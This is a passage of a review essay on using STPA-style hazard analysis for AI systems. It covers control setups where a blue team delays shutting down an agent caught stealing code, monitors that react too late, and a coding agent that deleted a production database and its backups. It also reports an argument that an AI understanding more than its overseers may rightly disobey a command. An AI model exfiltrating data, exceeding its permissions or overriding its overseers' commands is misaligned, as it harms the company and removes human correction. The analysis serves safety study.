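They tested the idea on a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the model lacked the rules, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule an event and email the participants under the rules. The search includes tool calls that an LLM would rarely make, so the result does not depend on the LLM behaving well.

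The result depends on correct labels. If the calendar software marks a medical appointment as public, the rules will let the agent email it to anyone. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting LLMs to tools, has only a few optional labels, which developers are advised not to trust. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. They have not yet built the program that intercepts tool calls or tried the rules on real tools.

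They also use only part of STPA, going from stakeholders to losses to requirements without drawing a control structure or working through the four types of unsafe control action. For instance, they warn that the agent might move a high-priority meeting, but neither of their rules prevents it. An analyst who asked when the command to change an event would be unsafe would probably have written a third rule to cover this.

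### A shutdown that comes too late

Mylius starts from a safety case sketch by Korbak and colleagues (2025). In this sketch, an AI company uses an LLM agent for research on sensitive code without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. Other AI models and a human auditor check its work. A group of developers called the blue team maintains these checks and can shut the agent down. The analysis covers only the period after deployment and focuses mainly on the risk that the agent sends the company's code to outsiders.

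The paper gives unsafe control actions (UCAs) for four control actions and a loss scenario for one UCA from each. Mylius chose these examples to illustrate a variety of causes and doesn't claim that they are the most dangerous. In the example least like a conventional software fault, the blue team delays a shutdown after the agent tries to steal data. The delay leads to 12 of the 18 hazards.

In the loss scenario, the blue team has detected the attempt, but the company wants to finish a high-priority research project. The team lets the agent complete its task under closer monitoring, wrongly believing that this will prevent the theft. Security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers, and the people making the decision underestimate how much damage a theft would do. The agent keeps running and the company loses the code. Staff have also learned that they can override the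 shutdown procedure when a project is important enough.

The monitoring works throughout this scenario, so a more accurate monitor would not help. In Thomas's scheme, the problem is in the controller, which has correct information but acts unsafely.

This conflict is already in the list of losses, because a shutdown guards against L1 (loss of intellectual property) but causes L2 (loss of research productivity). If the company's leaders ranked L1 above L2 before launch, the blue team would not have to argue about which matters more during an attempted theft.

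Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. However, Mylius compares STPA with the safety case sketch, which was never meant to be complete, and accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. An experienced manager could also have predicted commercial pressure without any method. STPA adds a link from that pressure to a particular command and the hazards that follow if the command comes late.

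### Safeguards that fall behind the model

Carlucci and colleagues analyse a generic company reconstructed from safety frameworks, risk reports and other public documents. They assume it already has access controls, automated monitoring, human code review and sandboxes (restricted environments for running code), then ask how it could still lose control. Of their six losses, they concentrate on the theft of intellectual property and the loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure.

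The researchers used a simple control structure, in which a safety and security team and a software engineer direct a coding agent that changes the company's code. These three controllers have seven control actions in total, for which the researchers listed 22 UCAs. An LLM then drafted about 250 loss scenarios. These were too detailed to be useful, so a second copy of the LLM grouped them into 35 general patterns.

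The paper follows one hazard through every step:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard H-4 | Safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do |
| Constraints | Safeguards must always be strong enough for the model. If they are not, the company must detect this and strengthen them or restrict the model. If losses have occurred, it must halt the model and audit what it did |
| UCA | The safety team stops the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output |
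| First loss scenario | The team knows that it must act, but the approval procedure takes too long |
| Second loss scenario | The warning exists but is delayed or lost before it reaches the team |

Some of the public documents describe people reviewing alerts about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. If an agent works for two hours and makes a harmful code change after ten minutes, a person sees the alert about 140 minutes after the change, when other programs may already be using the code. This can happen without any component failing or any reviewer missing a deadline.

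The chain has two weaknesses. First, stopping an agent late allows an existing mismatch between safeguards and abilities to do harm, but it does not create the mismatch. Second, the late stop better fits H-6, the hazard that the agent works faster than people can detect problems and intervene, but the researchers link it to H-1, H-2 and H-4. They link H-6 only to two of the agent's own actions, so an engineer who started from H-6 would not find the late stop.

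Second, none of the seven control actions strengthens a safeguard or decides which version of the model to deploy. The engineer can meet half of the constraint by changing the agent's permissions to restrict it, but nobody in the diagram can meet the other half. The list of UCAs therefore omits the case where managers deploy a stronger model before the monitors are ready for it.

The researchers do find that case with a companion method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks for ways that ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause harm. In one of its four patterns, the company upgrades the model overnight, but its monitors are still tuned to the old one. In another, exceptions to permissions accumulate over months, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers have more and more code to check. An STPA with managers in the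 control structure could have covered the upgrade too.

### What companies' public documents leave out

The third method in the study, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is for systems that exist mainly on paper. Analysts take a description of how a system is supposed to operate and check whether each control loop is complete and whether the controllers have adequate responsibilities and coordinate with each other. AI companies do not publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the companies' documents and existing laws. When the sources did not specify some aspect of governance, the researchers recorded a gap instead of guessing.

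They found about 50 points that were incomplete or inconsistent. The documents say much more about monitoring and code review than about who sets the policies behind them. For four control actions, they name nobody to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on which internal resources the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing or restricting a model, or sending its work elsewhere, when confidence in it falls
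- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The documents also describe four mechanisms that check the agent's changes or restrict what it can do, including sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, but they don't specify who writes the rules for these mechanisms. If staff grant one reasonable exception after another, each reviewer sees only one change, and nobody is responsible for noticing how permissive the rules have become.

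The researchers also report that a named executive can expand a model's deployment but that nobody has the power to reduce it. Their own table weakens this claim, since it lists the same executive as able to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. A narrower but still important gap remains, because the documents name nobody who can pause a model already in use if confidence in it falls.

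A company may have safety controls that its public documents don't mention. For example, it may have someone on duty day and night with the authority to pause a model, but not publish that person's role. It may also have good reasons to keep details of its monitoring from attackers. Public documents can also overstate a company's controls, by describing a procedure that its staff rarely follow.

Carlucci and colleagues consider it especially significant that outsiders cannot check the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, which correspond to duties under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. They recommend that companies publish summary figures, such as the time from an alert to an intervention, and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. An auditor could begin by asking who can pause the model and what information that person receives.

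### Causes of losing control, one part of the loop at a time

Barrett and colleagues take a more general approach. They draw a single loop in which people oversee a system that contains AI, then go through its parts and ask how the AI could cause each one to go wrong. This produces 16 loss scenarios, which they do not claim are exhaustive:

| Part of the loop | Scenarios | Examples |
|---|---|---|
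| The controller's rule for choosing actions | 5 | Safety constraints are missing, people act too slowly, or an organisation depends on the AI too much to switch it off |
| The controller's process model | 6 | People misjudge the AI's abilities or goals, or do not notice that its surroundings have changed |
| The controlled process | 4 | The AI ignores a command because its goals differ from those its designers intended |
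| The paths for commands and feedback | 1 | The AI rejects a genuine command as coming from an impostor |

They link these scenarios to characteristics of AI such as deception, speed and changes after an update. Someone doing an STPA can start from a hazard and use the table for prompts in step four, much as a HAZOP team uses guide words. A regulator can start from a characteristic, such as deception, and use the table to find the hazards it could cause.

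In one of the four scenarios for the controlled process, the AI understands the situation better than its overseers do and disobeys a command because following it would cause a hazard. If the overseers then force it to comply, they make things worse. Obedience therefore protects people only to the extent that the overseers' process model is accurate, so analysts should check that model before adding more ways to enforce commands.

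The researchers tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags bomb threats. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified threat. Staff check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations to see how well the agent is working. This feedback can be weak even if the agent is honest. Suppose the agent has missed five real threats among 100,000 unflagged conversations. Staff who read a random 1,000 of those conversations have about a 5% chance of seeing any of the five.

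Barrett and colleagues report that the table was straightforward to use and that many of its rows applied. But they wrote both the table and the example, so this is weak evidence that the table would help anyone else. They define loss of control as any case in which a system operates outside its safety constraints. By that definition, a chat monitor that misses a threat is out of control even if staff could switch it off at any moment. Carlucci and colleagues use the term much more narrowly, so the two sets of findings cannot simply be combined.

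### No measure of harm prevented

The four studies rest on public documents, a published sketch or invented examples. None of the researchers had a company's internal records, and none measured whether the analysis reduced harm. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their hazards because they have no data on how often each occurs. They add that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw a different control structure.

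The three studies of oversight agree that people may stop an AI too late, or not at all, for organisational reasons. This is plausible, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the studies were not independent. Sean Fillingham co-wrote two of the papers, and both acknowledge discussions with Mylius.

Mylius recommends a pilot in which one or two people at an AI company apply STPA to a single threat, compare the results with those of the company's current methods and record the cost. The pilot would be more informative than another analysis of a generic company. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from disasters in other fields, leaves open whether STAMP's usefulness extends to AI. It also warns that the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people may mistake passing it for being safe.

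### Incidents involving AI agents

Real incidents offer another way to test these ideas. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records, including 336 in which a generative AI agent took the action itself. However, no STAMP-based analysis of a 2026 incident involving an LLM agent is known.

The closest published work concerns other kinds of AI. Omnex's *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of AV Fleets* (2026) models fleets of robotaxis. The work was prompted by a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars stopped and blocked several intersections.

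Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, sorted 100 incidents from a public database into 7 losses and 14 hazards. The most common losses were injury, death and property damage, and others included lost freedom and lost benefits. They conclude that neither the losses nor the hazards are specific to AI, although the UCAs and loss scenarios may be. If they are right, teams could reuse hazard lists from older industries and spend their time on the later steps.

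They also did a full CAST, the STAMP method for investigating accidents, on a health system's programme for high-risk patients. A model gave each patient a risk score. The health system automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

The engineers had trained the model to predict future costs from insurance claims. Some groups use less medical care than they need, so their claims understate how ill they are. Walsh and Schulker also ask why nobody corrected this badly chosen target. The engineers had limited knowledge of the patients' social circumstances and no better measure of need. Administrators approved a model they could not inspect, and nobody received information about how well it worked in use. Doctors trusted the scores and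 showed a similar bias in their own referrals.

They recommend predicting a different measure, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and publishing anonymised results. They also suggest giving doctors the final decision, but warn that this would work only if the doctors did not share the model's bias.

An investigator would need similar information about LLM agents but often cannot get it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* discusses a case in which OpenAI's agents breached another AI company, Hugging Face. The investigations that followed were voluntary and limited, and left important questions unanswered.

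A simpler incident shows what a CAST could add. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent misinterpreted a routine task, and the company's customers faced a 30-hour outage. Two hazards from Carlucci and colleagues seem to fit: the agent had more permissions than its task required, and it acted faster than anyone could intervene. The match suggests where to look for a remedy, though it doesn't count as a successful prediction because their paper came out after the incident. Removing the agent's permission to delete backups would have prevented it from deleting them, while a review that begins after 30 minutes would be 200 times too slow to stop a nine-second deletion. An investigator would still have to find out who gave the agent that permission and what they believed it could do.

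## How to judge an STPA, and the evidence that it finds more

None of the studies of LLM agents compared STPA with another method. Engineers in older industries have done so, and Leveson and Thomas make sweeping claims about the results. They write that in every evaluation, analysts using STPA found all the causal scenarios that others found with fault trees, FMECA, HAZOP and event trees, plus many more, often involving software or no failure at all. In some cases, they report, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA revealed its cause. They also say STPA was much cheaper than the other methods.

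The handbook is a practical manual that leaves out most references, and it supports this passage only with a footnote about talks at MIT's STAMP workshops. The claim covers every evaluation, so one trial in which STPA took longer or found no more is enough to refute it.

### Two trials outside MIT

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner published such a trial, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software*, in 2015, three years before the handbook. They had 21 students apply FTA, FMEA and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students identified a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA, which supports the handbook. But these beginners also took longer with STPA, contrary to the handbook's claim about cost.

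An experiment with students is a reasonable test of how quickly people learn a method, but a poor test of what specialists can do with it. An engineer who has done FMEAs for 20 years knows failure modes that students don't. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also weren't entirely neutral, since they develop a software tool for STPA.

Sulaman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a car's forward collision avoidance system, which is similar to automatic emergency braking. The two methods gave similar results, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that STPA always finds many more scenarios. The methods could still differ on other systems, because FMEA analysts who know cars well may ask from experience the questions that STPA would have prompted.

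### A worked example with wheel brakes

Leveson's own group compared STPA with ARP 4761, aviation's guidelines for safety assessments. In 2014 the group used STPA to analyse the aircraft wheel brakes that ARP 4761 includes as a worked example. The group concluded, as quoted on a mailing list under the title *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, that STPA identified hazards the ARP 4761 process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) presented the work at a conference in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* and argued that the existing process has limited effectiveness for modern aircraft.

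On the mailing list, Matthew Squair pointed out that the group had compared a worked example with a rerun of the same example. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, Ladkin (2014) replied that this is a standard way to compare methods, but was wary of generalising too far from the result. Ladkin still agreed that engineers have to do better than the traditional methods.

The caution is justified. Worked examples are short because they are written to teach a procedure, and a real assessment team might have found some of the missing hazards. The STPA analysts could also see where the earlier analysis had stopped. But engineers learn from such examples what to look for, so if the example leaves out operators' mistakes, some of its readers probably will too.

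### What regulators found when they tried it

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a larger test that aviation regulators carried out. About 20 experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learned STPA and tried it on real systems, along with experts from NASA, the UN's aviation agency, and the European and Brazilian regulators. More than 80% of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

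Professional teams had already assessed these systems by the standard methods, and some safety problems had since emerged in operation. One strength of the project's design was that the participants did not learn about those problems until they had finished their own analyses. They found real flaws in design, requirements and operations that the professional teams had missed.

But the STPA of each system came after the standard assessment, and the project plan had no group that assessed the systems a second time with fault trees. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from STPA and how much from assessing the systems again. The main findings come largely from surveys and interviews about what participants thought of the method, and don't include a count of the flaws that participants found, missed or reported wrongly.

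Most participants believed STPA would catch the Boeing 737 MAX's automation and human factors problems more reliably than current practice. They were judging in hindsight, since two of these aircraft had crashed years earlier. A later list in the same report repeats the finding without "most", which makes it sound unanimous.

Thomas co-developed STPA, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors. They acknowledge that nobody tried the method on a full certification project and that the agencies took no official position. The project is still decent evidence that experienced people from outside MIT can use STPA to find important flaws, but it is much weaker evidence that they would find more than equally motivated people using another method.

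The regulators also noticed a problem with all the published evidence. A company that finds new weaknesses with a new method has little reason to tell its regulator, because that could delay certification. Some of STPA's best results may therefore never be published. The same may be true of its failures, since companies rarely give talks about analyses that wasted months of work.

### Google's pilot and later analyses

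Google first used STPA in 2020, and Falzone and Thomas described a pilot there in 2021. Mylius quotes the result that two engineers, working part-time for five months, identified defects, and that finding them at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

If "part-time" means half-time, the pilot took about five engineer-months, a small effort compared with four major incidents at a company with billions of users. But the figure of four is a judgement about what would have happened, made by engineers who already knew which defects turned out to matter. Readers also need to know how many major incidents the analysis would not have prevented, because four out of five would be a much better result than four out of 50.

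Google's engineers explained one outage in more detail in a December 2024 article published by USENIX, a computing association. A program called the quota rightsizer reduces the computing resources reserved for a service that does not use them all. In 2021, it received a figure for one critical service's usage that was far too low, so it scheduled a large cut. The cut was delayed for several weeks to give people time to object, but nobody was notified, and it caused a significant outage when it took effect.

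The program did what its designers intended. An STPA analyst would ask when reducing a quota is unsafe, and then how the program could be wrong about what a service needs. Google's engineers had paid close attention to the rule for adjusting quotas but understood less about the readings it used. The article does not establish that anyone wrote this scenario down before the outage, so the case illustrates the method but does not test it. The engineers add that analyses of other complex systems have found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage.

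A better test involved a program that Google had not yet built. Theo Klein, a Google engineer, describes it in a Google podcast episode, *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. The program was meant to update road closures on Google Maps by comparing each new list of closures with the previous one and applying the differences. Everyone who looked at the design approved it.

Suppose 25th Street first appears on the second list, but the request to close it on the map fails. The third list also includes 25th Street, so the program finds no difference between the lists and never retries the request. If the street is closed for a parade, Google Maps will send drivers into the parade. The program's process model depends on the previous list matching the map. Comparing each new list with the map itself would remove that dependence.

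The developers found three flaws in the first hour and a half and asked for more sessions. In all, five engineers found seven flaws in about 27 hours, including the time spent rewriting the design. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) gives the total as 26 hours and estimates that fixing the flaws in production would have taken months.

They present this as a case where no component failed, but the sequence starts with a failed request. An FMEA analyst who considered that failure and traced its effects as far as the next list would have found the same flaw. The case shows that STPA can improve a design that reviewers have already approved, at a stage when changing it is cheap. It does not show that STPA was the quickest way to do so, because no other team spent 27 hours reviewing the design by a different method.

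### An STPA that failed

Published accounts of failed STPA projects are harder to find, which makes *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) unusually useful. It reports an audit of a government-funded project in which a talented team had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system without producing what its sponsor expected. The auditors interviewed the people involved and scored the work on 70 items based on the SAE J3307 standard, from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed).

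| Score | Items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

The team therefore earned 12 of a possible 204 points. It had used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of the required work. The standard came out only in March 2025, so the team could not have followed it from the start. Thomas and Young blame the team's lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training in STPA, and a plan for reviews, participation and quality control.

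They note that people might otherwise have concluded that STPA doesn't work. Their explanation is believable when the score is this low, but the reasoning could easily become circular. If every failure is blamed on the team, no result could count against STPA. Auditors could check the explanation by scoring many projects without knowing how they turned out. If successful projects also scored mostly zeros, the items would have little to do with success.

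### How much work it takes

Published figures for how much effort an STPA takes vary widely, partly because the analyses differ in scope. In *STPA for program management* (2025), two facilitators and a programme's owner met for about an hour a week to analyse how a team curates training material on generative AI. Thomas and Young cite a US Air Force team that took one or two weeks to learn STPA and then apply it before test flights of an AI-flown aircraft.

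| Analysis | Reported effort |
|---|---|
| Google's pilot | Two engineers, part-time for five months |
| Google's most complex systems | Engineer-weeks for each |
| Google's road closure design | 26 or 27 engineer-hours |
| Training material on generative AI | About 50 hours over four months |
| AI-flown aircraft | One to two weeks |

Most of these figures exclude the time it takes to become good at STPA. Thomas and Van Houdt write that a facilitator typically needs years of experience leading large, successful projects. A company's first STPA may therefore depend on hiring one of a small group of specialists.

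Training people in STPA can be slow, as Google found with its own staff. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, recalls a two-day workshop on control structures where participants struggled to choose the right level of detail and instructors struggled to learn about seven software systems at once. Google later offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. It filled within days, but only about half of those registered came, and most of those who attended never tried STPA on their own systems. Google has since been preparing short recordings with homework, so that people begin analysing their own system as they learn.

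Whether STPA is burdensome depends on what it replaces. The regulators described the traditional aviation methods as burdensome too, especially for new companies without the staff to apply them. An aircraft maker might save time by using STPA if it could drop some of its existing paperwork, but not if it had to do both. An AI company that currently relies on informal workshops would almost certainly spend more time. Mylius replies that the effort should be proportionate to the possible harm, and that a company can reuse much of an analysis for later products.

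### More findings and better findings

A longer list of scenarios isn't necessarily a better one. Suppose team A reports 100 scenarios, and engineers confirm that 12 are real flaws. Team B reports 20, and engineers confirm ten, including four that team A missed. Team A reported five times as many scenarios but found only two more real flaws, and a company that relied on team A alone would miss the four that only team B found. A fair comparison has to include the confirmed flaws, their severity, and how many each method missed.

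STPA's supporters can reply that checking a harmless scenario may take only minutes, while missing a real one could kill people. This is a good argument for accepting some false alarms, but it weakens as the list of scenarios grows, because engineers eventually stop reading carefully. Thomas and Young themselves advise against handing over long spreadsheets and recommend highlighting the most relevant findings.

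A team needs a way to rank its findings, but STPA does not supply probabilities. Mylius argues that judgement may be the best available guide for frontier AI because there is little data on severe harm. Klein similarly argues that accurate probabilities for software are very hard to get without a great many samples.

Klein's team at Google Maps instead considers how many ways a loss scenario could occur and, above all, how much it would cost to prevent. Klein and colleagues place the possible fixes on a grid:

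| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| High impact | Quick wins | Big projects |
| Low impact | Fill-in jobs | Thankless tasks |

This is a practical way to plan a team's work, but someone still has to estimate the impact, and counting the ways a loss could occur is a crude substitute for estimating its likelihood. Ten causes that each occur once in 1,000 years together produce a loss about once a century, so they are far less urgent than a single cause that occurs every month. Ranking by cost also tempts managers to put off an expensive fix for a catastrophic scenario while they finish a dozen cheap ones.

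Mylius suggests setting priorities earlier. The team chooses the losses that matter most, and in step three it keeps only the unsafe control actions that could lead to them. This avoids comparing hundreds of scenarios, and it suits an AI company mainly worried about a few catastrophic outcomes. As with Berger's scores, the team risks dropping something before learning enough about it.

### When to stop, and whether two analysts would agree

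Analysts can tell when they have considered all four types of unsafe control action for every command in the diagram, but not when they have found every context or cause.

Klein says that Google usually performs only about 20% of an STPA, because by then the engineers have found so much. In the road closure case they examined about a fifth of the control structure. Stopping when the team has plenty to fix is a sensible use of engineers' time, but the team learns nothing about the part it didn't examine. Jeffrey Snover, another Google engineer, accepts that this departs from the MIT approach, which Snover associates with nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, where engineers have to solve every problem. An AI company that stops at 20% should therefore not present the result as a full STPA in a safety case.

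A team can get a rough idea of how much it has missed from a technique that biologists use to count fish. Two analysts work separately on the same system. If they find *a* and *b* scenarios, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

total ≈ a × b / m.

Suppose one analyst finds 30 scenarios and the other finds 24, with 18 in common. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together they have found 36, so about four are missing. If they had six in common, the estimate would be 120, and they would have found only 48.

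The formula assumes that the analysts work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. But people with the same training tend to notice and overlook the same things. That makes *m* too large and the estimate too low, so a team should treat it as a minimum. The estimate is still more informative than knowing that everyone has run out of ideas.

The comparison also exposes disagreements between analysts. Carlucci and colleagues expected other people working from the same documents to draw a different control structure, which is plausible given the trouble Google's trainees had with the level of detail. Mylius answers the charge of subjectivity by pointing to the lack of data for quantitative methods. That is a fair defence of using judgement, but it doesn't help a manager whose two experts disagree. Traceability helps more, because the experts can follow their links back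 to the assumption they disagree on.

### LLMs as analysts

A second analysis costs much less if an LLM does it. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi and colleagues tried using ChatGPT for STPA of automatic emergency braking and a system for managing electricity demand. They found ChatGPT too unreliable to use without human involvement, but people working with it in a carefully designed way could outperform human experts alone. Models have changed so much since then that the study is now mainly of historical interest.

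*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that creates a blank entry for each type of unsafe control action for every command. The LLM must fill in each entry or explain why that type does not apply, so it cannot skip one. But the LLM also writes the losses, hazards and control structure, and the tool does not check these for omissions. If the LLM left out the supervisor's command to unfreeze an account in the refund service, the tool would create no entries for that command, and the finished table would still look complete.

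The researchers then applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools like their own. The hazards included an LLM call that nobody logs, a report that goes out with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. They derived 29 rules from these hazards, 21 on what the tool writes and eight on how people and software run it.

The researchers also gave LLMs the tool's own design to analyse, to see whether the models could derive the rules themselves. Two stronger models together produced 18 of the 21 writing rules and all eight operating rules. A weaker pair produced 12 writing rules and three operating rules, so the results depended heavily on the choice of model. However, the researchers counted a rule as present if the text contained certain wording, which does not show that the analysis was correct. An LLM judge agreed only modestly with this count, scoring 0.39,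 where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

On 20 adversarial test prompts, the writing rules raised the tool's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. This result is useful for instructing the tool, but it does not establish that engineers using the tool would find more flaws in a real aircraft or chatbot.

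Comparing the outputs of two models turned out to be surprisingly difficult. The researchers' first method matched items by their identifiers and reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. Their next method measured how many words two items share:

similarity = words in both / words in either.

Two phrases with a word-overlap similarity above 0.4 could count as a match. "Supervisor suspends agent late" and "supervisor delays suspending agent" mean the same thing, but they share only two of six distinct words, so their similarity is 0.33 and the program would treat them as different. A method that compares meanings found match rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher for most parts of the analysis.

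The same difficulty affects trials with human analysts. A claim that one method found 50 scenarios and another found 30 depends on which scenarios someone decided to count as the same. If one team splits a scenario into three and the other does not, the counts will differ even though the teams found the same flaw.

Tetteh and colleagues also report an early experiment that seemed to show a jump to full coverage of the tool's own hazards. When they repeated the test with fixed settings, the jump disappeared, and the version with no rules covered the most hazards. One impressive run of an LLM is therefore weak evidence, including when the LLM is doing a safety analysis.

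LLMs also make it almost effortless to produce long lists. Carlucci and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both had to condense the lists that LLMs helped them write. A thick report is therefore no longer a reliable sign that somebody thought hard about the system. An LLM is probably most useful as the second analyst, suggesting causes that people can check against the real design.

### A checklist for reviewers

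A reviewer who has only a day can start with these checks:

| What to check | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| An experienced person guided the work, the team had training, and someone planned the reviews | The team in the government audit had none of these |
| Someone who did not draw the control structure has looked for missing controllers and commands | A table can look complete when a command is missing from the diagram |
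| Each controller receives the information it needs, and people hear about dangerous changes in time to stop them | Nobody at Google received a notice of the quota cut |
| Engineers have confirmed that the real design allows the most serious scenarios | A long list may contain few real flaws |
| The team has recorded what it did not analyse and why it stopped | Google often stops after about 20% of an STPA |
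| Managers have not put off a catastrophic scenario only because the fix is expensive | Ranking by cost favours cheap fixes |
| A second analyst has repeated part of the work independently, and the two have compared results by meaning | Analysts may draw different diagrams, and different wording can hide agreement |
| If an LLM helped, the team recorded the model and settings, repeated the run, and checked every "not applicable" | Tetteh and colleagues' early result disappeared on repetition |
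| Any claim that STPA beat another method states who did each analysis, how long they had, and what they already knew | The wheel brake analysts reran a published example, and the regulators took a second look at systems that others had already assessed |
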